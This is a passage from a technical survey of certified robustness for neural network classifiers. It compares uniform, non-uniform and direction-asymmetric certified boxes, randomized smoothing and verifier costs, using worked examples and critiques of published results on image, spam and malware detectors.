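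One option is to set wider limits on features that correlate strongly with the correct answer or contribute most to the network's output, since an attacker will want to change those. By contrast, maximizing volume made the linear classifier's box narrower along the more important feature.

Another option uses the covariance of the data, so that a change counts as smaller if it preserves the usual relations between features. In a set of German loan applications, loan size and repayment period have a correlation of 0.62, so raising both by one standard deviation counts as a smaller change than raising only one.

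Erdemir and colleagues report certificates only for spam detection, using 31 features of Twitter accounts. The table shows the share of 1,000 spam accounts that a method based on linear programming certified.

| Certified region | Network trained on uniform changes | Network trained on covariance-weighted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 34.7% | 43.0% |
| Weighted by contribution to the output | 72.6% | 74.7% |
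| Weighted by correlation with the label | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Weighted by covariance | 80.2% | 81.3% |

Each row compares the two networks on the same region, and weighted training helps in every case. The differences between rows are harder to interpret. Erdemir and colleagues scale the correlation weights so that none exceeds 1, and give $\epsilon = 0.3$ for all regions. By that definition, the weighted region contains the uniform ball and cannot be easier to certify. The regions in the experiment probably differed in size from the stated ones, so the higher percentages do not show that weighting gives a stronger guarantee.

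With randomized smoothing, the certified share rose from 51.0% with uniform training and noise to 90.1% when both used the covariance of legitimate accounts. The published radius formula uses the chi distribution where the standard theorem uses the normal distribution, which makes the radius too small but leaves the certificates valid. With 31 features and a vote of 0.99, the formula gives a radius of about 1.72, while the standard theorem gives 2.33.

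For malware and credit data, Erdemir and colleagues measured only resistance to particular attacks. On malicious PDF files, weighted training raised the share of failed attacks from 87.4% to 92.9%. On loan applications, the gain was at most about three percentage points. For Windows malware, the best defence used expert knowledge of which features the attacks could alter. At the largest training budget, it stopped 95.8% of attacks, compared with 88.4% for uniform training and at most 89.7% for weights taken from data.

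### When the assumed threat is wrong

A certificate gives no guarantee against changes outside the assumed set. MalSets, for example, does not cover attacks that remove or disguise features. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are feasible but leave them out of scope.

Gimenez and colleagues measured what can happen when the assumption fails. They ran eight attacks against detectors that used one of two feature sets. One was a set of 40 hand-picked features that are hard for an attacker to lower, and the other was EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. Some EMBER features record each byte value's share of a file, so an attacker can lower them just by adding bytes of other values. Detection quality in the table is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious program above a random harmless one.

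| Features | Network | Detection quality | Malware that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | Ordinary | 89.9% | 100% |
| Hand-picked | Monotone | 69.0% | 100% |
| EMBER | Ordinary | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone | 87.4% | 71.5% |

On EMBER, the monotone network had no valid guarantee and was easier to evade than the ordinary one. On the hand-picked features, its guarantee was valid, but detection quality was much lower. The ordinary network also resisted the same attacks, though without a guarantee.

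Gimenez and colleagues also tried to learn from examples what an attacker can do. An attacker may replace one system call with an equivalent one, which lowers one count and raises another but leaves their sum unchanged. Their program, ERDALT, learns such combinations from known attacks and feeds them to a monotone network. On EMBER it resisted 96.0% of attacks and had a detection quality of 93.0%. The guarantee covers only the kinds of change seen in training, so a new kind of attack may still succeed.

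A small ball is often the wrong threat model for malware too, but researchers have adapted randomized smoothing to files. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) lists several such systems, including DRSM for programs and CertRob for PDF documents, and proposes a method aimed at metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code.

A defender can also combine a ball with a monotone detector. If the detector gives the sensitive answer throughout a ball, it still gives that answer after an attacker moves the input within the ball and then adds any amount of content. The two-neuron network is monotone when its features lie between 0 and 1. At $(0.7, 0.9)$, its $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.125 therefore certifies every input in that range with $x_1 > 0.575$ and $x_2 > 0.775$. Each feature can rise to any value up to 1 or fall by less than 0.125.

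## Whether asymmetric regions are tighter

Li and colleagues conclude that their program Amoeba gives "much tighter" bounds than earlier methods. Researchers use "tight" for two properties of a certificate. Output tightness is how close the computed limits on a network's scores are to the true limits over a given region. Coverage is how much of the safe set, the set of all valid inputs that receive the same answer, the region contains. Separate limits for each input feature and direction increase coverage. As a side effect, they can also change output tightness, sometimes for the worse.

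### Output tightness

Chiu and colleagues call their 2026 verifier tight in the sense of output tightness. The user supplies an ellipsoid with a separate semi-axis for each feature, and the verifier computes a lower bound on the score inside it. The verifier is tight if this bound is close to the true minimum. Because the user chooses the region, a tight bound does not show that the region's shape is a good one.

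Liu and colleagues use two toy networks to show how much output tightness can vary over the same region. Both take two inputs that start at the same value and can each change by up to 0.1. The first has one hidden neuron and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The second adds another neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, so its output is the distance between the two inputs.

| Network | True range of the output | Interval bound propagation | Linear relaxation |
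|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Two neurons | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 |

Interval propagation handles each ReLU exactly but adds worst cases that cannot occur together. Linear relaxation lets contributions of opposite sign cancel, although it only approximates each ReLU.

The shape of the region can make these errors smaller or larger. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the answer is safe while $s$ stays below 1.35. For the uniform box with half-width 0.1 around $(0.5, 0.5)$, interval propagation gives $s \le 1.4$, although the true maximum is 1.2. Suppose instead that the first feature can only fall and the second can only rise, each by up to 0.2. The area and the true maximum stay the same, but $x_1 - x_2$ is now never positive, so the second neuron always outputs 0 and interval propagation gives exactly 1.2.

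Asymmetry can also loosen the computed limit. If the original uniform box is extended so that its second feature can fall to 0, the true maximum stays at 1.2, but the computed limit rises from 1.4 to 1.8. A direction-asymmetric box can therefore be safe and still fail the check by a wide margin.

### Four boxes for one classifier

Output tightness is not a problem when the score is linear. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a paper on speeding up verifiers, proves that the midpoint and half-width formula of interval propagation gives the exact minimum of a linear function over a box.

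Suppose a classifier has two features $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, and its answer stays the same while the score

$$3a + b - 1.4$$

is positive. At the input $(0.5, 0.5)$ the score is 0.6, which is the margin. The safe set covers 0.7 of the unit square.

In a uniform box with half-width $r$, the score can fall by $3r + r = 4r$, so $r$ can reach 0.15. In the non-uniform box with the largest area, each feature accounts for half the margin, so the half-widths are $0.3/3 = 0.1$ for $a$ and $0.3/1 = 0.3$ for $b$.

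With separate limits for each direction, only decreases use up margin, because raising either feature raises the score. Both upward limits can therefore extend to the edge of the range. If $a$ can fall by $d_1$ and $b$ by $d_2$, the largest box maximizes

$$(0.5 + d_1)(0.5 + d_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 3d_1 + d_2 \le 0.6.$$

Using margin on $b$ always adds more area than using it on $a$, so $b$ gets as much as possible. The second feature reaches 0 after falling by 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.1 for $a$. The first feature can then fall by only $0.1/3$, or about 0.033.

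A fourth box keeps the uniform box's lower limits of 0.35 and extends only its upper limits to 1. The table compares the four boxes, each of which must stop just short of the decision boundary.

| Box | Range of $a$ | Range of $b$ | Area | Share of the safe set | Contains the uniform box? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest uniform | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.09 | 13% | – |
| Largest non-uniform | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.12 | 17% | No |
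| Uniform, extended upward | 0.35 to 1 | 0.35 to 1 | 0.4225 | 60% | Yes |
| Largest direction-asymmetric | 0.467 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.533 | 76% | No |

The largest box has almost six times the area of the uniform one, but it leaves out some safe inputs that the uniform box includes. One of them is $(0.4, 0.5)$, where the first feature has fallen by 0.1 and the score is still 0.3. The extended uniform box has less area than the largest box but contains the whole uniform box. No safe box larger than the extended one does, because the uniform box already allows decreases that use up the whole margin.

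Eiras and colleagues capture this difference by calling one certificate superior to another only if its region contains the other's. By this standard, the largest non-uniform box in the example is neither better nor worse than the uniform one. The same is true for any linear classifier in which every feature matters and the valid range does not cut the box, because a non-uniform box that contained the largest uniform box and extended further in some feature would exceed the margin. Separate half-widths can therefore add room in one feature only by reducing it in another, whereas separate directions can add room without reducing it elsewhere.

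Loose output bounds reduce this advantage in a network. In the two-neuron network, the largest uniform box that interval propagation can prove safe has an area of 0.031. Extending both lower limits to 0 would be safe and would increase the area to 0.345, but interval propagation can prove only the extension of the first feature, which gives 0.103. Any extension of the second feature raises the computed bound, and the uniform box already leaves no provable margin.

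### When a limit falls to zero

Amoeba's objective depends only on the sum of each feature's two limits, so the largest box may leave no room in a dangerous direction, as in the two-neuron network. In the example, the first feature can decrease only because the valid range limits how far the second can decrease. If the second feature could go down to −0.1, the largest box would use the entire margin on it and allow no decrease in the first.

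For a linear score, the features that lose their protection are those with a large weight and plenty of room in the harmless direction. The region is already long along such a feature, so extending it adds little in proportion, and the large weight means each unit of extension uses up more of the score margin. In the example, the product of weight and room in the harmless direction is 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. An attacker would prefer to lower $a$, since each unit of change in $a$ changes the score three times as much as a unit of change in $b$.

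One remedy is to set a minimum for every limit, so that no direction gets less room than the uniform bound provides. Eiras and colleagues impose the equivalent condition on ellipsoids, but Li and colleagues solve a problem without such a minimum. In the worked example, a minimum of 0.15 produces the extended uniform box, which has 21% less area than the largest box.

### Measured gains from separate half-widths

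Liu and colleagues compared uniform and non-uniform boxes on ten networks. They used the same algorithm to compute the output limits for both shapes, so the difference in size comes from the shape and the search. The comparison may understate the possible gain from non-uniform boxes, because binary search reliably finds the largest uniform box that the method can prove, while the gradient search for a non-uniform box can stop too early.

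The networks classified MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, and SVHN photographs of house numbers. Each network had three hidden layers. For each dataset and layer size, one network had ordinary training and another had adversarial training with changes of up to 0.1, where pixel values run from −1 to 1. The table shows the average uniform half-width, the average geometric mean of the non-uniform half-widths, and the ratio between them.

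| Images | Neurons per layer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 0.0295 → 0.0349 (1.18) | 0.0692 → 0.1678 (2.42) |
| MNIST | 300 | 0.0309 → 0.0350 (1.13) | 0.0507 → 0.1404 (2.77) |
| MNIST | 500 | 0.0319 → 0.0360 (1.13) | 0.0436 → 0.1167 (2.68) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | 0.0134 → 0.0141 (1.05) | 0.0208 → 0.0306 (1.47) |
| SVHN | 1,024 | 0.0022 → 0.0072 (3.27) | 0.0054 → 0.0281 (5.20) |

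The ratio is larger after adversarial training in all five pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on fewer features, so the program can widen the box along the others with little loss. For one MNIST image and an adversarially trained network, the uniform half-width was 0.0568, but some features had non-uniform half-widths of about 0.4.

A linear classifier shows what the ratio measures. From the formulas for its largest uniform and non-uniform boxes, the ratio of the mean widths is

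$$\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of } |a_i|}{\text{geometric mean of } |a_i|}.$$

In the worked example the ratio is $2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.15. It is 1 when all features are equally sensitive and grows as their sensitivities become more unequal. Every feature with an above-average weight has a smaller allowed perturbation than in the uniform box.

Suppose half of an image's pixels have a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 0.01. The non-uniform box then has about five times the mean width of the uniform one, close to the highest ratio in the table. But it allows the sensitive pixels, those with a weight of 1, only half as much change as the uniform box does, while it allows the other pixels about 50 times as much. The ratio can therefore be high even when the box protects the network substantially less where it is most fragile. Liu and colleagues note that even in their two-dimensional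 experiment, a box with a larger area need not be wider in both features.

### Measured gains from separate directions

Li and colleagues tested Amoeba on 16 networks for the same three datasets, using 2,000 correctly classified test images from each. Amoeba's boxes had a larger mean width than the uniform and non-uniform boxes on every network. They highlight an ordinarily trained Fashion-MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, where the mean width of Amoeba's boxes was 1.41 times that of the uniform boxes and 1.33 times that of the non-uniform ones.

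These two figures imply that the non-uniform boxes were only about 1.06 times as wide as the uniform ones. This is close to the ratio of 1.05 that Liu and colleagues found for a larger Fashion-MNIST network with ordinary training. On this kind of network, most of the gain seems to come from separating the two directions rather than separating the features.

Shape's share of the 1.41 is less certain, because Li and colleagues do not say whether all three programs used the same output limits. The uniform baseline comes from a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that, like Liu's program, uses linear relaxation. If each baseline used its own limits, Amoeba was probably at a disadvantage, since its interval limits are usually looser on networks of this size. The gain from shape alone would then be larger than reported.

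The measure of width could shift the result the other way. Amoeba's figure is based on the full side of the box, the sum of the downward and upward limits, whereas Liu and colleagues report half-widths. Comparing a full side with a half-width would double the ratio. If the output limits were equally tight and the search succeeded, this mistake would produce ratios of at least 2, because the boxes Amoeba can choose from include every symmetric one. The reported ratios of 1.41 and 1.33 therefore suggest that the baselines also used full sides, but looser output limits could have made Amoeba's boxes smaller and hidden the doubling.

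### Room outside the valid range

Neither group's published optimization problem clips the box to valid pixel values, which *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) does when it defines the inputs to check. Part of a box may therefore contain no real images. Without clipping, the worked example would have no largest box, since both upward limits could grow forever. In a large network, interval limits usually prevent this, because nearly every change moves some neuron in a direction the calculation counts as harmful.

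Clipping symmetric boxes often leaves the ratio of their side lengths unchanged. Half of a black pixel's interval is invalid in both the uniform and the non-uniform box, so clipping halves both intervals. The ratios in Liu's table should therefore be fairly reliable for images that are mostly pure black and white.

Amoeba's ratios are more sensitive to clipping. If half the pixels in an image are pure black, clipping a uniform box divides its mean width by $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, which equals Amoeba's whole reported gain. Amoeba's box shrinks by the same factor if its intervals for the black pixels are centred, and doesn't shrink if they extend only upward. If even one of these intervals extends only downward, clipping reduces both that interval's width and the box's mean width to zero. The published averages do not show which case is typical, so clipping could considerably increase the reported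 gain or eliminate it.

### Why volumes mislead

An image in Fashion-MNIST has 784 pixels, so Li and colleagues convert their ratios into volumes $1.41^{784}$ (about $10^{117}$) and $1.33^{784}$ (about $10^{97}$) times the baselines. These figures are so large mostly because of the exponent. A box only 1% wider in every feature has about 2,400 times the volume, and even the smallest ratio in Liu's table, 1.05, becomes roughly $10^{17}$. Raising a ratio of averages to a power also does not give the average ratio of volumes across images.

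Li and colleagues argue that a larger certified region approximates the safe set more closely, because the region cannot cross the decision boundary. A larger region does cover more of the safe set, but in high dimensions any box can cover a negligible fraction of it. Consider 784 features between 0 and 1, and a classifier whose answer depends only on whether their sum exceeds 392. The safe set is half of all possible inputs. The largest safe box lets every feature range from 0.5 to 1, and it contains less than one part in $10^{235}$ of the safe set. Increasing a region's volume by a factor of $10^{117}$ can therefore still leave almost all of the safe set uncovered.

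Volume can also grow enormously while the ordinary radius hardly changes. In an ImageNet experiment with $\ell_1$ certificates, Eiras and colleagues compared balls with shaped regions, fitting the noise to each image in both cases. The average ordinary radius was 0.729 for the balls and 0.730 for the largest balls inside the shaped regions, while the measure based on volume rose from 0.729 to 1.513. For an image with 150,528 values, this increase corresponds to a volume more than $10^{47{,}000}$ times as large. In this experiment, the shaped regions added almost no protection against an attacker limited by $\ell_1$ distance.

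Mean width avoids the huge exponents but still counts space that no real input occupies. On Liu's scale, one of the 255 brightness steps is about 0.0078. The average uniform half-width for the ordinary SVHN network was 0.0022, less than a third of a step, so a typical box contained no other image whose pixels are stored in whole brightness steps. The non-uniform mean, 0.0072, was more than three times as large but still less than one step.

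Text has the same problem, because a ball around the numerical representation of a sentence may contain no other valid sentence, as *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) notes. It recommends boxes with a lower and an upper limit for each dimension, which can fit a group of inputs or describe a region that isn't tied to any single input. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) object more broadly to regions around reference points. They consider such regions a fair test of robustness but too restrictive to verify unseen test data, and favour specifications based on a network's internal representations. Counting the realistic inputs inside each region would address this concern better than measuring the region's volume.

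Erdemir and colleagues compare shapes without using volume. For adversarial training, they scaled the uniform and non-uniform regions so that the average $\ell_2$ length of the changes was about equal, then measured how many separately generated attacks each network stopped. This tests whether a shape suits a particular threat, which would matter more to a defender than the share of the safe set it covers. But it does not measure certified regions, and their certification experiment did not match the sizes this way.

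### Comparisons with more exact verifiers

Tighter bounds on a network's output can enlarge a certified region more than a better shape does. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested their program MaRVeL on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a PDF malware dataset. The average side of its boxes was 5.1 times as long as with earlier methods. Those methods already allowed unequal sides, so the gain mainly reflects MaRVeL's more exact verifier and different search. MaRVeL also kept its boxes within the valid input range, so invalid inputs did not inflate their size.

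MaRVeL's 5.1 is not directly comparable with Amoeba's 1.41, because MaRVeL maximizes the ordinary average of the sides instead of their geometric mean. An ordinary average can be large just because a box is very long in a few features. In the worked example, the non-uniform box with the largest average side has half-widths of about 0.033 and 0.5. Its average side is 0.533, which is 78% larger than the uniform box's 0.3, but its area is only 0.067, which is 26% smaller than the uniform box's 0.09.

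A region with a single radius can also cover more if its centre can move. The extended uniform box in the example is a square with half-width 0.325, centred at $(0.675, 0.675)$. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) searches for large safe balls of this kind. It uses mixed-integer programming to find the nearest adversarial example, which determines the largest safe ball around the current centre. It then finds boundary points in other directions, moves the centre to the average of these points, and repeats until the radius stops changing.

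For Li's classifier that outputs 0 for inputs up to 0.5, moving the ball's centre from the input 0.3 to 0.25 allows a radius of 0.25, which covers the whole safe interval. The usual symmetric region therefore covers little both because its centre is fixed at the input and because of its shape. The disadvantage of moving the centre is that the search aims for a large ball and does not require the original input to stay well inside it. A second version of the program combines many balls to fill more of the safe set.

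*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) measures coverage more directly. Its method encloses safe inputs in polytopes (regions with flat faces) and estimates their volume or computes it exactly, so it can check whether at least a required share of a given input region is safe. In the worked example, a single polytope bounded by the line $3a + b = 1.4$ and the edges of the unit square covers the entire safe set, while the best box covers 76%.

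No published study appears to compare uniform, non-uniform and direction-asymmetric boxes on the same networks with α,β-CROWN or another current verifier. The existing measurements come from small networks and mostly from older methods for bounding outputs. A more informative test would use one verifier for all three shapes, keep every box inside the valid input range, and measure how often the asymmetric box contains the largest uniform one.

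## What asymmetric certification costs

The time a verifier takes to check a box does not depend on whether the box is symmetric, so the extra computation in asymmetric certification goes into finding the box. A uniform bound has one unknown, a non-uniform bound has one per feature, and a direction-asymmetric bound has two per feature. For a colour photograph with 3,072 values, that makes 1, 3,072 or 6,144 unknowns.

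### Checking a given box

Interval bound propagation multiplies each layer's weights by the midpoints of the incoming box, and the absolute values of the weights by the box's half-widths. If every layer has $n$ neurons, each of these products takes $n^2$ multiplications, so $N$ layers take about $2Nn^2$. Liu and colleagues write this as $O(Nn^2)$, which leaves out the constant factor. The count is the same for symmetric and asymmetric boxes because the original input doesn't have to be at the midpoint.

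Linear relaxation takes more computation because the program stores a matrix for each earlier layer, showing how the approximation errors made there affect the current layer. To move forward one layer, the program multiplies all these matrices by the next weight matrix, and each product takes $n^3$ multiplications. The number of stored matrices grows by one per layer, so $N$ layers need about $N^2/2$ products, or $O(N^2n^3)$ multiplications in total.

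Even for a modest network with 784 input pixels, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and 10 classes, interval propagation takes about 5.8 million multiplications and linear relaxation takes about 2.7 billion, or 470 times as many. The difference in running time is usually smaller because graphics processors compute large matrix products efficiently. Memory can also be a limit. Liu's version uses the same slope for the upper and lower line of each neuron, so it needs one matrix, while CROWN, which is otherwise identical, needs four.

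The shape of the box makes no difference to an exact verifier either. Every point in a box with midpoint $\mu$ and half-widths $r$ has the form $\mu + r \odot t$, where each entry of $t$ lies between −1 and 1. The first layer therefore computes

$$W(\mu + r \odot t) + b = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(r))\,t + (W\mu + b).$$

Checking a network on an asymmetric box is equivalent to checking it on a uniform box of half-width 1 after rescaling the first layer's weights and changing its bias. Any program that can check uniform boxes can therefore check asymmetric ones, and the change to the network takes little compute.

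*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* found that checking time grows roughly exponentially with the size of the region once the verifier has to refine its first bounds, so a large asymmetric box may take longer to check than the small uniform box it replaces. The paper's program, VeeP, splits a large range of brightness, contrast or colour changes into pieces and uses earlier checks to predict the best size for the next piece. With a 90-minute limit, it certified on average 96% of the largest certifiable range in 29 minutes, while ordinary branch and bound certified 74% in 54 minutes. This splitting works because only a few quantities vary; halving a 784-pixel box along every pixel would produce about $10^{236}$ pieces.

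Trying a faster verifier first can also save time. In the experiment from *Cascading Robustness Verification* described earlier, the slower verifier took 156 minutes on its own. Running the faster one first and the slower one only on the remaining inputs took 72 minutes.

### Searching for the best box

Binary search can narrow a radius between 0 and 0.4 to an interval of about 0.0001 in twelve checks. It works because the only remedy for a failed check is a smaller radius. If a box with 784 separate half-widths fails, the program has to decide which of them to reduce, and the failed check doesn't indicate which. Trying every combination of just ten values per half-width would take $10^{784}$ checks.

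Gradients solve this problem by measuring how much each half-width affects the guaranteed margin. Changing one limit at a time to estimate these effects would take 6,144 extra checks per step for a direction-asymmetric box around a colour photograph. Backpropagation computes them all together in a small multiple of the time one check takes. Doubling the number of unknowns therefore adds little time to each step, and the total time depends mostly on how many steps the search takes.

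Liu and colleagues recompute the output limits at every step and acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation. They suggest searching with faster, approximate limits and using strict limits only for the final check, which would keep the certificate sound. Their experiments took several hours on a machine with a single graphics processor.

Fixing the proportions of the box in advance and searching only for its overall size takes less computation. Boxes with the same proportions around the same input are nested, so binary search works again, even if the upward and downward limits differ. The proportions could come from an earlier search around a similar image.

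### Published running times

Li and colleagues compared the average running time of their program Amoeba with that of a uniform method and that of Liu's non-uniform method. The fully connected networks have three hidden layers, and the table gives the number of neurons in each. The convolutional networks are small LeNet-type networks.

| Network | Uniform | Non-uniform | Amoeba | Amoeba compared with uniform |
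|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons | 1.26 s | 1.41 s | 1.51 s | +20% |
| MNIST, 300 neurons | 1.31 s | 1.66 s | 1.88 s | +44% |
| MNIST, 500 neurons | 1.85 s | 2.47 s | 2.76 s | +49% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.23 s | 1.24 s | 1.24 s | +1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 100 neurons | 1.23 s | 1.43 s | 1.53 s | +24% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 1.23 s | 1.24 s | 1.24 s | +1% |
| SVHN, 300 neurons | 2.63 s | 4.01 s | 4.79 s | +82% |
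| SVHN, convolutional | 1.29 s | 1.30 s | 1.31 s | +2% |

Li and colleagues call the extra time "negligible", citing the smallest MNIST network, where Amoeba takes 0.1 seconds longer than Liu's program. The extra time is negligible for the convolutional networks, but not for the fully connected SVHN network, which has 3,072 inputs and takes 82% longer with Amoeba than with the uniform method. Almost two thirds of that increase comes from giving each feature its own half-width, and the rest comes from separating the two directions.

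The true overhead may be larger than these percentages. The uniform method takes 1.23 seconds on both a fully connected and a convolutional network, which suggests that every measurement includes about that much fixed running time. Subtracting 1.23 seconds from each SVHN time would raise the overhead from 82% to about 150%.

Li and colleagues do not report the hardware, the number of iterations or the batch size for these measurements. Without the number of iterations, readers cannot tell whether Amoeba is slower because each step takes longer or because it takes more steps. If the other two programs used linear relaxation, searching for an asymmetric shape also adds more time than the table shows, because Amoeba's interval bounds need far fewer multiplications than linear relaxation does. Li and colleagues list efficiency as a limitation of the method.

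### Sampling and closed formulas

In randomized smoothing, almost all the time goes into classifying noisy copies of the image. Hong and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image for their method UCAN, but its noise generator runs only once for each image. On ImageNet, with four V100 graphics processors, certification took 27.43 seconds per image with the generator and 27.09 seconds with ordinary noise, a difference of 1.3%. Training the generator took about 32 minutes on a newer H100 processor, but they do not name the dataset.

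Fitting the noise by optimization takes more computation. ANCER's gradient steps run the classifier forward and backward on 10,000 extra noisy copies of every image. Noise that tilts the certified ellipsoid would need far more memory. The matrix describing that noise would take about 91 gigabytes in single precision for one ImageNet photograph, nearly three times the memory of one of the V100 processors.

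A closed formula avoids both searching and sampling. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* reports these average times per input, in seconds:

| Method | Digits | Malware | Shirts | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex network | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Network with a known Lipschitz constant | 0.0005 | – | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 2.16 | 111.9 | 2.41 | 5.78 |
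| α,β-CROWN, one radius | 6.09 | 6.14 | 6.43 | 9.13 |

The feature-convex certificate needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. On malware, it is about 38,000 times as fast as Gaussian smoothing. The times for α,β-CROWN come from a smaller network. They cover only a single check of whether a prediction is robust at a fixed radius, so finding a radius by binary search would take several times as long.

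The speed comes from the closed formula and has little to do with asymmetry. On digits, the Lipschitz network's symmetric certificate is about three times as fast to compute as the feature-convex one. But a feature-convex network without a feature map gives the asymmetric region with no extra computation, because the gradient that determines the radius also defines the whole certified half-space. The drawback is the restriction on the network's weights, which lowered accuracy on the harder images.

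### What NP-completeness implies

Deciding exactly whether a box contains an input with a different answer is NP-complete for ReLU networks. An adversarial example is easy to check once found, but a method that could always decide quickly whether one exists would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. So unless P = NP, no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on every network and every box.

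This result concerns the hardest cases, so it does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. It also does not show that exact verification must take exponential time. The exponential worst-case time mentioned in the first section describes existing complete methods, and a substantially faster exact method could exist even if P ≠ NP.

NP-completeness doesn't limit incomplete methods in the same way, because they don't have to prove every safe box safe. Interval propagation, for example, always finishes after about $2Nn^2$ multiplications.

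Verification is NP-complete, but asymmetric boxes are no harder to check than symmetric ones, because rescaling the first layer turns one problem into the other. Finding the largest asymmetric box is probably hard, since even confirming that a proposed box is safe is hard in general. Li and colleagues argue that it must be at least as hard as symmetric certification because the symmetric problem is a special case. This does not follow, because removing a restriction on the solutions can make a problem easier. Linear programs, for example, are easy to solve but become NP-hard if the solutions must be whole numbers. With an exact verifier, binary search can find the largest uniform box to a chosen precision in about a dozen checks, but this method does not work when every side can vary separately.

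### How large a network each method has handled

Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, because difficulty also depends on the verifier, the size of the region and the type of network. The table shows some of the largest cases in the experiments described above and in the 2026 verification competition.

| Task | Network | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a specified region | VGGNet16, 138 million parameters | about 150,000 |
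| Searching for a non-uniform box (Liu and colleagues) | Three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, about 5.3 million weights | 3,072 |
| Searching for a direction-asymmetric box (Li and colleagues) | Three hidden layers of 300 neurons, about 1.1 million weights | 3,072 |
| Smoothing with shaped noise (Hong and colleagues) | ResNet-50, about 26 million parameters | 150,528 |
| Closed formula for one class | Feature-convex network with hidden layers of 200 and 50 neurons | 262,144 |

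The first row shows what verifiers attempted, which may be more than they proved. Ladner and colleagues list 18 questions about VGGNet16 with a total time limit of six hours, an average of 20 minutes each. Some of these questions change only a few pixels, which makes them much easier than questions about a box that allows every pixel to change. The type of network matters too. The vision transformers in one problem set have at most 76,000 parameters, while the convolutional networks in another have at least 2.5 million, although both sets use 3,072 input values.

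The competition also shows how much further checking a given box has advanced than searching for one. Its problems with separate limits for every pixel, taken from camera movements, involve networks of up to 7.4 million parameters. The sentence classifiers with unequal boxes have only about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. In both cases, someone specifies the box before the verifier starts.

Smoothing handles a much larger network than either box search in the table, but its guarantee is probabilistic and covers only the majority vote.

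Much of the software for larger searches already exists. α,β-CROWN's bound propagation runs on graphics processors and supports residual networks and transformers, and Liu's search can use any output limits that are differentiable with respect to the half-widths. Each step would then require one bound calculation and its derivatives. The limits would also have to be tight, because with loose limits the search would find only very small boxes. Li and colleagues name tight output limits as the main challenge in extending Amoeba to larger networks.

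## Whether a symmetric certificate can hide vulnerable inputs

If a certificate is sound, an attacker cannot change the model's answer by moving the input within the certified region, whatever the region's shape. In randomized smoothing, this guarantee holds with a stated probability and applies only to the majority vote, so the base classifier may still give different answers inside the region.

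A symmetric certificate can still miss weaknesses in four ways. The radius does not show which feature or direction is weak. An average over many inputs can rise while the hardest ones stay unprotected. The ball can contain inputs for which the guaranteed answer is wrong. Finally, certificates at test inputs give little information about other inputs. Asymmetric regions largely solve the first problem but not the others, and they can make the third worse.

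### Which feature and which direction

Consider an example with three classifiers that each take two features, $a$ and $b$, between 0 and 1. Their scores are $3a + b - 1.4$, $a + 3b - 1.4$ and $2a + 2b - 1.4$, and each classifier's answer stays the same while its score is positive. At the input $(0.5, 0.5)$, all three have a margin of 0.6 and a largest uniform box with half-width 0.15, so someone who knows only this radius cannot tell them apart. But lowering $a$ alone changes the first classifier's answer once $a$ has fallen by 0.2 and the third's once it has fallen by 0.3, and it never changes the second's.

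The shape of a certified region can supply this information. Liu and colleagues drew the half-widths of their non-uniform boxes as pictures, with one value per pixel, for networks that tell handwritten ones from sevens. The pictures looked like noise for an ordinary network, but for an adversarially trained network the half-widths were small near the top of the image, where a seven has the horizontal stroke that people use to tell it from a one.

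Li and colleagues plotted the total width of each pixel's interval and found that these plots can be misleading. For adversarially trained, fully connected networks, the sensitive pixels formed an ellipse for every digit and a coat-like shape for every item of clothing, including a boot. Only the convolutional networks produced outlines that resembled the input image.

The difference between the upward and downward limits was more informative. If a pixel can brighten a lot but darken only a little, the network's answer depends on that pixel being bright. For one T-shirt, the total widths were similar on the shirt and where long sleeves would have been, which explains the coat-like shape. But the upward limits were larger on the shirt, and the downward limits were larger in the sleeve area. The network's answer therefore depended partly on the absence of long sleeves, which a symmetric region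 cannot reveal because its upward and downward limits are equal.

Li and colleagues tested these explanations on 2,000 images per network and found that they were similar for images of the same class. This shows that the explanations are consistent, but they could still be incorrect. Li and colleagues argue that the explanations are faithful by design because they come from the network's response to changes. But the limits also depend on the proof method. In the two-neuron network from the first section, linear relaxation gave one feature half the width of the other only because its bound was looser for that feature.

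A feature can also have a small limit even when larger changes to it alone would be safe, because the box allows all features to change together. For the score $3a + b - 1.4$, the box with the largest area lets $a$ fall by only 0.033, although $a$ could safely fall by almost 0.2 if $b$ stayed the same.

#### Whether one shape fits every input

If the weak features were the same for every input, one picture could describe the whole network. Liu and colleagues found very high cosine similarities between boxes, but Li and colleagues objected that large entries dominate this measure and used the Wasserstein distance instead. The similarities are also less striking because, as Liu and colleagues note, two random vectors with 784 entries between 0 and 1 already have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The least similar pair of boxes scored only 0.50 in their ordinary network and 0.91 after adversarial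 training.

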